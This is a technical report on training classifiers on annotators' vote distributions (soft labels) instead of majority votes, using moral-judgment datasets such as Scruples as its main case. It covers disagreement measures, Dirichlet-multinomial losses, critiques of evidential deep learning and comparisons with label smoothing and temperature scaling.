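# Training on annotators' label distributions instead of majority votes, and whether it helps more on moral judgments

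## Majority votes, label distributions and why annotators disagree

A text classifier sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. When several people label the same text and disagree, researchers usually keep the most common answer and discard the rest. Over the past decade or so, a growing number of researchers have argued for training on all the answers instead. Moral judgment seems a natural place to try this, since people often disagree about right and wrong without anyone having made a careless mistake.

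In an invented example, a woman refuses to lend her brother her car for a job interview because he returned it dented last time, and he misses the interview. Of ten people who read the story, six say she did wrong and four say she didn't. A majority vote labels the story "wrong" and discards the four dissenting answers, so in the training data it looks the same as a story in which a man robs his grandmother and all ten readers condemn him. Real datasets contain both kinds of story. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) gathered some 32,000 personal anecdotes from an internet forum for *Scruples* and found some clear-cut and others divisive. In one clear-cut anecdote, the writer shut the door on a salesperson who had barely spoken, and all seven voters sided with the writer.

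The learning method here is supervised classification, which adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the labels on a large set of items. The model can then label items that no person has looked at. The people who supply the labels, whether crowd workers, trained coders or forum commenters, are called annotators. The label that most annotators chose is the majority-vote label. Papers often call it the hard label or the gold label, though "gold" implies that it is correct. Dividing the car story's vote counts, 6 and 4, by the total of ten gives its label distribution, 0.6 and 0.4, which many papers call a soft label.

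Unlike the raw counts, the distribution doesn't show how many people voted. Six out of ten and 600 out of 1,000 give the same distribution, but the first is a much less reliable estimate of what people in general think. If 60% of a large public would blame the woman, a new panel of ten drawn at random from it would lean the other way about one time in six and tie about one time in five. So when the split is close, even the majority-vote label depends partly on chance.

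### Why ten people might split

The vote alone does not show why the annotators disagreed. Some of the four may have carelessly missed the line about the interview. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. The interviewees attributed such errors mostly to tiredness or to shortcuts such as labelling by keyword, and less often to cheating.

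Annotators may also disagree because the instructions were unclear. "Did wrong" could mean that the woman acted immorally or only that she acted unkindly, so annotators who agree about her could still answer differently. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a plainer example. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", "Berlin" could count as a place or as an organisation, and annotators will differ until somebody writes a rule for city names that stand for governments.

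The text may leave out information a reader needs. Readers can't tell from the story whether the woman had promised the car. Similarly, whether a post with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the post may not show. Harvey and colleagues distinguish missing information from unclear instructions because better instructions cannot supply a missing fact.

A fourth possibility is that a voter was torn. Someone who half blames the woman still has to tick one box, and might tick the other next week. A form that allows only one answer doesn't record this uncertainty, so Basile, Cabitza and colleagues recommend letting annotators choose several labels or state how confident they are (*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, 2021).

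Finally, the voters may hold opposed values. One thinks that family comes before property, and another thinks that an owner may always say no. Neither is confused or undecided, and more facts about the car would probably not make them agree.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, separates systematic variation in annotators' labels from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. For example, stories about family loyalty may split people reliably, and a model could learn that from the text, but it can't learn which annotator was tired. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares several finer lists of causes, including one with 13 subcategories for offensive language alone, and notes that the lists largely overlap at the top level but differ in the details of each task. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers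 toxic comments, includes a category for "true" randomness, meaning disagreement with no further cause to find.

People who run annotation projects do not always make these distinctions. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that managers often treated every low-agreement label as an error and refused to pay large groups of annotators, even when the amount of disagreement suggested that the task was faulty. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes crowd workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they can lose pay for dissenting. A unanimous vote may therefore hide disagreement that no training method can recover.

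### Measuring a split

For a single item, the usual measure of how split the vote is comes from information theory. If $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when everyone agrees, to 1 bit, when the vote is evenly split. With five labels, the maximum is about 2.3 bits.

| Votes (wrong / not wrong) | Majority-vote label | Label distribution | Entropy |
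|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | wrong | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | wrong | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 6 / 4 | wrong | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 60 / 40 | wrong | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.97 |

By this measure, a 6-to-4 vote is almost as divided as a vote can be, although it gives the same majority label as a unanimous vote. Entropy does not depend on the number of voters, as the last two rows show, or on why they disagree, so ten careless annotators and ten principled ones can produce the same value.

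Researchers want to know how far annotators agree beyond chance across a whole data set. Raw percentages of agreement are misleading. Artstein gives the example of a text with over 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to the rare category that two annotators are looking for. If each annotator marks a completely different 200, they still agree on 98% of the text.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

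$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that actually occurred and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the same labels had fallen on the items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In Krippendorff's smallest example, Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. That sounds passable. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0s, so random labelling would make them disagree on about 44% of items, and they in fact disagree on 40%. Alpha is $1 - 0.40/0.442$, or about 0.095. In Artstein's case it falls just below zero. The measure works with any number of annotators and with gaps in the data, which is handy because annotators rarely all label the same items.

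A low alpha does not necessarily mean that annotators were careless or inconsistent. Suppose they split 6 to 4 on every story, with the majority choosing "wrong" for half the stories and "not wrong" for the other half. Alpha would be roughly zero, which Krippendorff interprets as an absence of reliability, even if every annotator answered carefully and would answer the same way again. High agreement does not guarantee good labels either, since annotators can share a misreading. Harvey and colleagues, who also reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, found no settled threshold for good agreement. Their interviewees often aimed for a high score anyway, because reviewers expect one.

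### Noise around a true label, or information

The older position holds that every item has one true label and that disagreement is noise around it. Majority voting is the simplest method based on this view. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) relates it to what voting theorists call epistemic voting, where voting is used to find a fact and the best voting rule depends on how voters err. A more careful method, which goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that item $i$ has a hidden true label $z_i$ and that annotator $j$ reports a label $y_{ij}$ with probability $p(y_{ij} \mid z_i, a_j)$, where $a_j$ describes that annotator's tendencies to err. The procedure guesses the true labels, uses the guesses to estimate how often each annotator errs, and then revises the guesses, giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats the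 last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

Where there is a fact to find, this works well. If eleven annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. Apply the same assumptions to the car story, though, and the result is odd. Six votes against four give odds of $(0.7/0.3)^2$, about 5.4 to 1, so the model should be 84% sure that the woman did wrong. With 60 votes against 40 the odds pass twenty million to one. On the rival reading, 60 against 40 is simply better evidence that about 60% of people blame her. More votes make the first model surer of her guilt and the second surer that people are divided. (A method that estimates accuracy from the data would not hold on to 70% if it met many such splits, but it would still put them down to unreliable annotators.)

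Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, used medical text to make the best-known early case for the rival reading. Their annotators labeled how two terms in a sentence were related. Everyone agreed on a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. The votes were split on one that says DDT was the wartime weapon against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. The level of agreement showed which sentence was the clearer training example, so Aroyo and Welty kept the vote counts for every relation. They found that the pattern of votes stabilized at about 15 annotators per sentence, and that ten were too few. That figure comes from a task with more than a dozen possible answers and may not carry over to a yes-or-no moral question.

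They still tried to catch bad work. They counted annotators as low quality if they kept disagreeing with the crowd and also resembled no other annotator. They set the unclear sentences aside before checking, so that annotators weren't penalized for being given confusing ones. Disagreement can therefore be treated as information even when some votes are thrown out. Their philosophical premise, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, seems a good deal stronger than the method needs. A label distribution records what people judge, so someone who thinks there is a correct answer about the woman and her car can still want a model that predicts how people's judgments will be split.

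In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the more neutral term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all hold. Plank reserves "error" for things like slips of attention, and accepts that a single true label makes sense for questions such as whether a photograph contains a bird. Telling variation from error in an actual set of votes is difficult, and Plank lists it as an open challenge.

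The name perspectivism comes from the group around Basile and Cabitza. In its weak form, researchers collect many labels per item but still reduce them to one. In the strong form, which is the subject of this report, they keep the differing labels through training and evaluation. Basile and colleagues apply the idea beyond matters of taste, citing pathologists whose chance-corrected agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides was only 0.25. They acknowledge that hiring several annotators per item is expensive, that standard training methods are designed for one label per item, and that models are harder to evaluate without a single correct answer.

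### When a split vote is an error

Whether a dissenting vote is a mistake depends on what the annotators were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own views, from prescriptive instructions, which give them a rule to apply, such as a social media company's content policy. Under prescriptive instructions, a split vote means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and either problem should be fixed. Under descriptive instructions, a split may be the difference in views that the researcher wanted to record, though carelessness can still contribute to it.

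They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators in three groups of 20. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with a short definition instead of the guidelines.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
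|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is another chance-corrected measure of agreement, closely related to alpha. In the third row, annotators given a definition without detailed rules disagreed about as much as those simply asked for their opinion, and on much the same posts, so annotators with thin instructions apparently fall back on their own views. According to Röttger and colleagues, the creators of most data sets in the field had not chosen between prescribing rules and asking for opinions. A researcher who reuses votes from such a data set cannot easily tell which of them are errors.

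The jump to 94% does not show that the guidelines made the labels more accurate. Aroyo and Welty had already objected that detailed rules remove disagreement without improving quality. For example, one official rulebook required annotators to record that Monica Lewinsky was located in Washington because a sentence mentioned her getting away from it. Guidelines make labels more consistent, which may be all that a company enforcing a policy wants. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, so that a later reader can trace a disputed label to the rule behind it.

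A question like the one about the woman and her car is normally descriptive, since no rulebook settles it and the voters are giving their own opinion. It is therefore reasonable to keep the four dissenting votes, but experiments have to show whether doing so is useful. The first comparison is between a model trained on all the votes and one trained on the majority vote. Which does better can depend on how they are scored. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers introducing such methods still scored them against majority-vote labels. By that measure, a model that predicts the 6-to-4 split exactly scores no higher than one that predicts "wrong" with complete confidence.

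The second question is whether the gain is larger on moral data than on other subjective tasks such as hate speech, irony or sentiment. It could be, if disagreements on moral data come mostly from opposed values and those values are stable enough to learn. But hate speech data may contain much of the same signal. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 study by Davani and colleagues in which annotators' moral values shaped their judgments of offensive language more strongly than their region or culture did. Moral data sets also differ from the others in how many people vote on each item and how evenly they split, and either difference could produce a larger gain unrelated to morality.

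## What each training target teaches a model

A classifier gives every possible label a score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The usual conversion is the softmax, $q_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_k$ is the score for label $k$. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels in the data. The standard loss is cross-entropy. For a target $p$ and a prediction $q$, it is

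$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

A label adds to the loss only if it has some weight in the target, and its contribution grows without limit as the label's predicted probability approaches zero.

For the story about the woman and her car, the majority-vote label is the target (1, 0) and the soft label is (0.6, 0.4). Two predictions then cost the following amounts:

| Predicted probability of "wrong" | Cost against the majority-vote label | Cost against the soft label |
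|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.673 |

Against the majority-vote label, more confidence in "wrong" is always cheaper, and the cost reaches zero at a probability of 1. Against the soft label, a probability of 1 would cost infinitely much, and 0.673 is the lowest cost that any prediction can achieve. That number is the entropy of the vote. (It was 0.97 in bits; losses use natural logarithms, which give 0.673.)

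The general rule, which Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use to justify training on soft labels, is

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the prediction equals the target and positive otherwise. For the prediction of 0.9, it is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311. The entropy of the votes does not depend on the model, so training can reduce only the KL divergence. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probabilities.

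### Stories that get the same prediction

A network does not produce an independent prediction for every story, because similar texts lead to similar outputs. Suppose that $M$ stories all get the same prediction $q$. If $p_{ik}$ is the share of votes for label $k$ on story $i$, their total cost is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_k p_{ik} \ln q_k = -M \sum_k \bar{p}_k \ln q_k$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the average of the $M$ vote shares for that label. The right-hand side is $M$ times the cross-entropy between $\bar{p}$ and $q$, so it is lowest at $q = \bar{p}$. The best the model can do is to output the average label distribution of the stories it cannot tell apart.

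The same algebra applies to majority-vote labels, except that $\bar{p}$ is the share of stories whose majority said "wrong". A model trained on majority votes therefore won't necessarily be overconfident. If the annotators unanimously condemn 60 of 100 similar stories and unanimously excuse the other 40, the model predicts 0.6 with either target. If they split 6 to 4 for "wrong" on all 100 stories, the model predicts 1 with the majority-vote target and 0.6 with the soft target.

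Most data will fall between these cases. Suppose that 60% of a large public would blame the main character in each of a set of stories, and that a new random panel judges each story. The majority label would be "wrong" for 60% of the stories with one person per panel, 68% with five, 73% with ten (if a coin toss settles ties), and 98% with a hundred. A model trained on majority votes would learn to output those percentages. The average soft label stays at 0.6 for any panel size.

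The ideal prediction is therefore the same whether a data set has one random vote per story or complete label distributions. More votes only make the target less noisy, but taking the majority changes the ideal prediction.

### Vote shares and vote counts

Another way to use all the votes is to treat each one as a separate training example. The car story then appears ten times, six times with the label "wrong" and four times with "not wrong". If $n_k$ people out of $N$ chose label $k$, the total cost is

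$$-\sum_k n_k \ln q_k = N \cdot H(n/N,\; q)$$

The loss on vote counts equals the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of voters. For a single story, the same prediction minimizes both. Across a data set, though, the count loss gives a story with 1,000 voters a hundred times the weight of a story with ten.

The weighting can change what the model learns. Suppose the model makes the same prediction for the car story, with 6 of 10 votes for "wrong", and a much more popular story, with 99 of 990. The soft-label loss is lowest at the plain average of the two shares, 0.35. The count loss is lowest at the pooled share, 105 out of 1,000, or about 0.1. Pooling would be better if both stories had the same underlying split, because it uses the votes more efficiently. If the splits differ, the car story has little effect on the pooled prediction. This is a practical problem with forum data, where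 Lourie and colleagues report a median of eight votes per anecdote, but some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others. When every item has the same number of voters, the two losses differ only by a constant factor.

With a panel of only three people, a label that nobody picks gets a share of zero, which is probably too low. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, tried applying a softmax to the vote counts instead of dividing them by the total. Every label then gets some probability, but the target also becomes sharper as votes accumulate. With two labels, a 60% majority becomes 0.73 with five votes, 0.88 with ten, and practically 1 with 100.

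In tests by Uma and colleagues, the altered target improved accuracy when items had few labels. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.0% on part-of-speech tagging, with five labels per item, and from 83.5% to 84.9% on photographs with about 2.5 labels each. It fell from 66.6% to 65.5% on images with about 51 labels each. They scored accuracy against reference answers, and no annotator had chosen the reference answer for 11% of the items in the two sparse data sets, so giving some probability to unchosen labels is sensible there. For a moral question with a real 60–40 split, a target that approaches certainty as more people vote would defeat the purpose of keeping the votes.

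*Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) also argues that the average of a few labels is a poor estimate of the true distribution. Its network therefore predicts a range of plausible label distributions for each recorded utterance.

### The Dirichlet-multinomial output

To score such a range against vote counts, start with a single label distribution $\pi$. If $N$ annotators vote independently and each chooses label $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the counts have the multinomial probability

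$$P(n \mid \pi) = \frac{N!}{\prod_k n_k!} \prod_k \pi_k^{n_k}$$

The negative logarithm of this expression is the count loss plus a constant. Now let $\pi$ itself be uncertain. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each label and the density

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

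The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial beyond whole numbers, with $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$. The average of $\pi_k$ is $\alpha_k / S$. The total $S$, called the concentration, controls how tightly the possible distributions cluster around that average.

The probability of the counts is the multinomial probability averaged over all values of $\pi$, each weighted by its Dirichlet density. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, which leaves one integral:

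$$\int \prod_k \pi_k^{n_k + \alpha_k - 1}\, d\pi = \frac{\prod_k \Gamma(n_k + \alpha_k)}{\Gamma(N + S)}$$

The integral has this value because the integrand is an unnormalised Dirichlet density with parameters $\alpha_k + n_k$. Putting the constants back gives the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

$$P(n \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(N+1)}{\prod_k \Gamma(n_k+1)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\Gamma(N+S)} \cdot \prod_k \frac{\Gamma(n_k+\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)}$$

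Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the vote counts. The formula printed in the *Scruples* paper has $\Gamma(N)$ and $\Gamma(n_k)$ in place of $\Gamma(N+1)$ and $\Gamma(n_k+1)$, so it breaks down whenever a label has no votes, since $\Gamma(0)$ is infinite. The difference does not affect what a model learns, because those factors contain only the vote counts and so drop out of the gradient, which determines how training changes the network.

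Lourie and colleagues set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, which makes the average label distribution

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{S} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This is the softmax. Adding the same amount $c$ to every score leaves the probabilities of an ordinary softmax unchanged, but in the Dirichlet version it multiplies the concentration $S$ by $e^c$. The overall level of the scores therefore determines the concentration, so the network needs no extra output for it.

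Five voters and two labels show what $S$ does. In every row below, the average probability of "wrong" is 0.5:

| Parameters | Chance that all five choose "wrong" |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.414 |
| (1, 1) | 0.167 |
| (20, 20) | 0.039 |
| Plain binomial | 0.031 |

Under a plain binomial with even odds, the probability that all five annotators vote "wrong" is $(1/2)^5$. Under a Dirichlet-multinomial with parameters (1, 1), it is $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac45 \cdot \frac56$, or one sixth, because each vote for "wrong" makes the next one more likely. With parameters (0.1, 0.1), all five annotators vote the same way 83% of the time. As the concentration (the sum of the parameters) grows, the model approaches the plain multinomial. *Leveraging Noisy Manual Labels as Useful Information* (2025) uses this limit to describe the Dirichlet-multinomial as a multinomial with extra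 variance.

*Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) trains with the same likelihood on ten votes per video clip, but sets each parameter to $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, where $e_k$ is a non-negative network output. No parameter can then fall below 1, which rules out the nearly all-or-nothing panels in the first row.

### What the concentration measures

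Lourie and colleagues adopted a Dirichlet output to separate a model's own uncertainty from disagreement among people. A softmax probability of 0.5 might mean that half of people would choose the label, or that everyone would agree but the model can't predict which way. The Dirichlet output should have a high concentration in the first case and a low one in the second.

A model trained on one vote per item can't learn the overall size of its Dirichlet parameters. When $N = 1$, the likelihood of a vote for label $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, where $S$ is the sum of the parameters, so (1, 1) and (20, 20) fit single votes equally well. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove this as part of a wider theorem in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights,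 and the estimated parameters differed widely between networks.

Two votes per item are enough to tell the cases apart. With an average of 0.5, the chance that both voters say "wrong" is 0.333 for beta-binomial parameters (1, 1), 0.256 for (20, 20) and 0.25 for a plain binomial. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of doctors deciding from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast, where a model predicts a 50% chance for each scan in a large group. If every scan is ambiguous, two doctors will disagree half the time. If half of the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, the doctors will always agree. One opinion per scan can't distinguish the two groups, because half of the opinions favor a cast in both.

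Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their model predicts two people's answers and may look at the first before predicting the second. If the first answer improves the second prediction, the model was missing something about the item. For a label $y$, they estimate the variance of its true probability as

$$V(y) = P(y)\,\big[P(y \text{ again} \mid y) - P(y)\big]$$

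For the (1, 1) Dirichlet, seeing one "wrong" raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.667, which gives a variance of 0.083. For the (20, 20) Dirichlet, the probability rises only to 0.512, which gives a variance of 0.006.

When several people vote on each story, the concentration can measure how much label distributions vary among stories that get the same prediction. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor whose predicted spread matches that variation also gives the correct average amount of human disagreement. Lourie and colleagues are right to this extent. The concentration should be low when a model gives the same prediction to unanimously condemned and unanimously excused stories, and high when it has picked out the evenly split ones.

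However, a flexible network can maximise the likelihood without learning the match. $P(n \mid \alpha)$ is an average of multinomial probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which occurs where $\pi$ equals the observed vote shares. A network that can memorise the votes on each training story therefore reduces its loss by concentrating the Dirichlet ever more tightly on those shares, and $S$ grows without limit. $S$ settles at a finite value only where the network gives the same output for several stories whose votes differ by more than chance would explain. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) makes a similar argument about a model of clicks on search results.

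$S$ can also be low for reasons other than the model's uncertainty. Forum commenters may read earlier verdicts and follow them, which makes the votes on each story more alike than independent votes would be. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the original post, partly to keep the votes independent, but commenters can read one another's direct replies too. The facial-expression paper says that poor clips, a badly fitting model or its small panels could also lower $S$, and it treats $S$ as one of four warning signals.

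"Controversy" can mean that individual annotators are torn or that they firmly disagree with each other. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) splits the variance of a label into three parts: variance within annotators, variance between annotators and variance due to the model's limited knowledge. One label per annotator isn't enough to separate the first two, so the Dirichlet-multinomial loss treats torn and firmly opposed annotators the same when their votes split the same way.

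### The critique of evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is the wider practice of having a network output a Dirichlet and reading its concentration as the amount of evidence behind a prediction. It usually works with one label per item, and it has drawn heavy criticism. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that data contain outcomes to check a predicted probability against, but nothing comparable for a model's degree of ignorance. The paper examines training objectives that average a loss over possible distributions drawn from the model's output. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, this average is never lower than the loss of the distributions' mean. The model therefore minimizes the objective by putting all its weight on a single distribution, with no uncertainty about it, even after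 a handful of observations.

Developers usually add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from a completely flat Dirichlet. Bengs and colleagues tested its effect by simulating coin tosses. They measured the remaining uncertainty about a fair coin on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). Without the penalty, it was 0 after both ten and 100,000 tosses. With the penalty, it was 1.58 after 100,000 tosses for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4.87 for $\lambda = 10$. A coin that came up heads 5% of the time gave nearly the same numbers. The reported uncertainty therefore depended heavily on the developer's choice of $\lambda$.

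Jürgens and colleagues checked the predicted spread against how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is retrained on fresh samples of data. The two differed substantially, whether or not the penalty was used. The researchers describe the penalty as fixing a total "uncertainty budget" for the training data.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the optimum of many of these losses. If $\eta_k$ is the true probability of label $k$ and the starting assumption is a flat Dirichlet, the ideal parameters are $1 + \nu\eta_k$, where $\nu$ is $1/\lambda$ in the penalised versions. With $K$ labels, the ideal concentration is then $K + \nu$ for every input and any amount of data, so it can't measure evidence. Shen and colleagues attribute the methods' practical successes to their ability to flag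 inputs unlike the training data. They propose training several models on resampled data and then training a single network to reproduce the variation among them, which takes more computing.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reply to the critics in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* by giving the method a Bayesian reading with three sources of uncertainty: the randomness of the label, the spread of possible label distributions, and uncertainty about the network's weights. Evidential methods use one fixed set of weights, which removes the third source, and Liu and colleagues take the concentration to express the second. Their reading makes the output easier to interpret, but they accept that this uncertainty does not vanish as data accumulate, which concedes the critics' main point that the output does not show how much the model has learned. The click-model paper cites a more modest defence,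 that evidential methods are a useful heuristic and not an exact measure.

Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested whether a separate output for the concentration would help. The model predicted the next character in *Moby-Dick*, and the concentration was supposed to track how often the preceding eight characters had occurred in training. Under a standard evidential loss, the concentration's correlation with those counts was 0.001 after adjusting for the model's confidence. When Wang trained the concentration directly on the counts, the correlation was 0.201 for sequences whose counts had been withheld. Even then, the concentration was much worse than ordinary entropy at identifying likely mistakes.

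These results do not apply directly to vote counts, because the losses that Bengs, Jürgens, Shen and their colleagues analyse compare a Dirichlet with single labels, whereas a panel's votes contain information about the spread. Bengs and colleagues say that comparing predictions with observed distributions would reward the learner for concentrating around the truth. Even with vote counts, though, a network's concentration does not show how much training data supports a prediction, and for an unfamiliar kind of story, no votes constrain the concentration. A better score for a Dirichlet-multinomial model is therefore evidence that the loss helps to predict votes, but it takes a separate test to show whether the model distinguishes uncertainty due to limited training data from human disagreement.

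### Comparing a predicted split with the real one

Cross-entropy and KL divergence can serve for scoring as well as training. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that both steps should use measures of this kind whenever the variation in labels is not error. Two other common measures are the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

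$$\mathrm{Manhattan}(p,q) = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)$$

Half the Manhattan distance is the total variation distance, and the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance. For the car story, with its actual vote of 0.6 to 0.4, the measures come out as follows:

| Predicted probability of "wrong" | KL divergence | Manhattan distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
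|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.60 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 1.175 | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.80 | 0.164 |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 0.60 | 0.046 |

KL divergence penalizes near-certain predictions far more than the other two measures do, so a method can improve its average KL considerably just by avoiding extreme predictions. Manhattan distance cannot exceed 2 and Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so a few very bad predictions cannot dominate an average. The prediction in the last row gets the majority wrong and counts as an error under aggregated evaluation, but by all three measures it is at least as close to the vote as 0.9, which gets the majority right. Two papers can therefore rank the same pair of models differently and both be correct.

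KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. With a prediction of 0.9, $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$ is 0.311 but $\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$ is 0.226. Both versions reach zero only when the prediction equals the votes. Singh and colleagues reject the second because, they argue, votes of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would make (1, 0, 0) the best prediction, but this is incorrect, since the divergence at that point is 0.51. The second version can, however, favour a single label when the model can't reproduce the real distribution.

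Plank also lists entropy correlation, which measures whether a model's predictions are most divided on the items where people are most divided. It does not depend on which label is ahead, so a model that reversed every vote would get a perfect score. For labels on an ordered scale, Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the labels are.

### Softer predictions without the votes

Soft labels discourage overconfidence, but so do some methods that don't use annotator disagreement. To show that the annotators' votes themselves help, an experiment has to compare soft labels with those methods too.

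Label smoothing takes a little probability from the majority-vote label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels. If $y_k$ is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others, the new target is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing sets the target to 0.95 for the majority label and 0.05 for the other. The car story, on which annotators split 6 to 4, gets the same target as the robbery, which they all condemned, so smoothing makes a model less confident in general without teaching it where people disagree.

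The advantage of soft labels over label smoothing may depend on the items. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared the two on old manuscripts, where the target was an expert's graded judgment rather than a vote. For regional style, the Jensen-Shannon gap between model and expert was 0.290 with hard labels, 0.216 with smoothing and 0.193 with soft labels, so smoothing achieved about three quarters of the improvement that soft labels did. Soft labels had a larger lead on transitional scripts, at 0.196 against 0.264 for smoothing. For the other property the paper classified, the two methods were nearly level, with smoothing slightly ahead on transitional scripts.

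*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern with real annotators. On items where people's labels varied, training on human soft labels gave a significantly lower KL divergence than training on the original labels or on synthetic soft labels. Where people's labels did not vary, training on human soft labels mostly did about as well as training on the new majority label.

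Temperature scaling is applied after training. It divides all the scores by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 softens every prediction, and developers choose its value on held-out data. With two labels, $T = 2$ lowers a predicted probability of 0.9 to 0.75. Lowering it to 0.6 requires a $T$ of about 5.4, which also lowers 0.99 to 0.70. Scaling never changes which label has the highest probability, and with two labels it can't change which of two stories the model predicts is more divisive.

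A rescaled majority-vote model can still be a strong competitor. With the random panels of ten used earlier, a majority-trained model would learn 0.73, 0.90 and 0.98 for groups of stories that 60%, 70% and 80% of the public would condemn. Dividing the log-odds of those outputs by 2.6 gives 0.60, 0.70 and 0.82, which is almost exactly right. In this idealised case, majority votes on many similar stories contain nearly all the information about how divided people are, and only the scale of the log-odds needs correcting. Rescaling fails with panels of a hundred, because the model would have to output 0.98 for the first group and more than 0.9999 for both of the others, and no realistic amount of data would be enough for it to learn the difference between those two. Soft labels should therefore have the clearest advantage over a rescaled majority-vote model when panels are large, or when a story's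 split depends on details that few other stories share.

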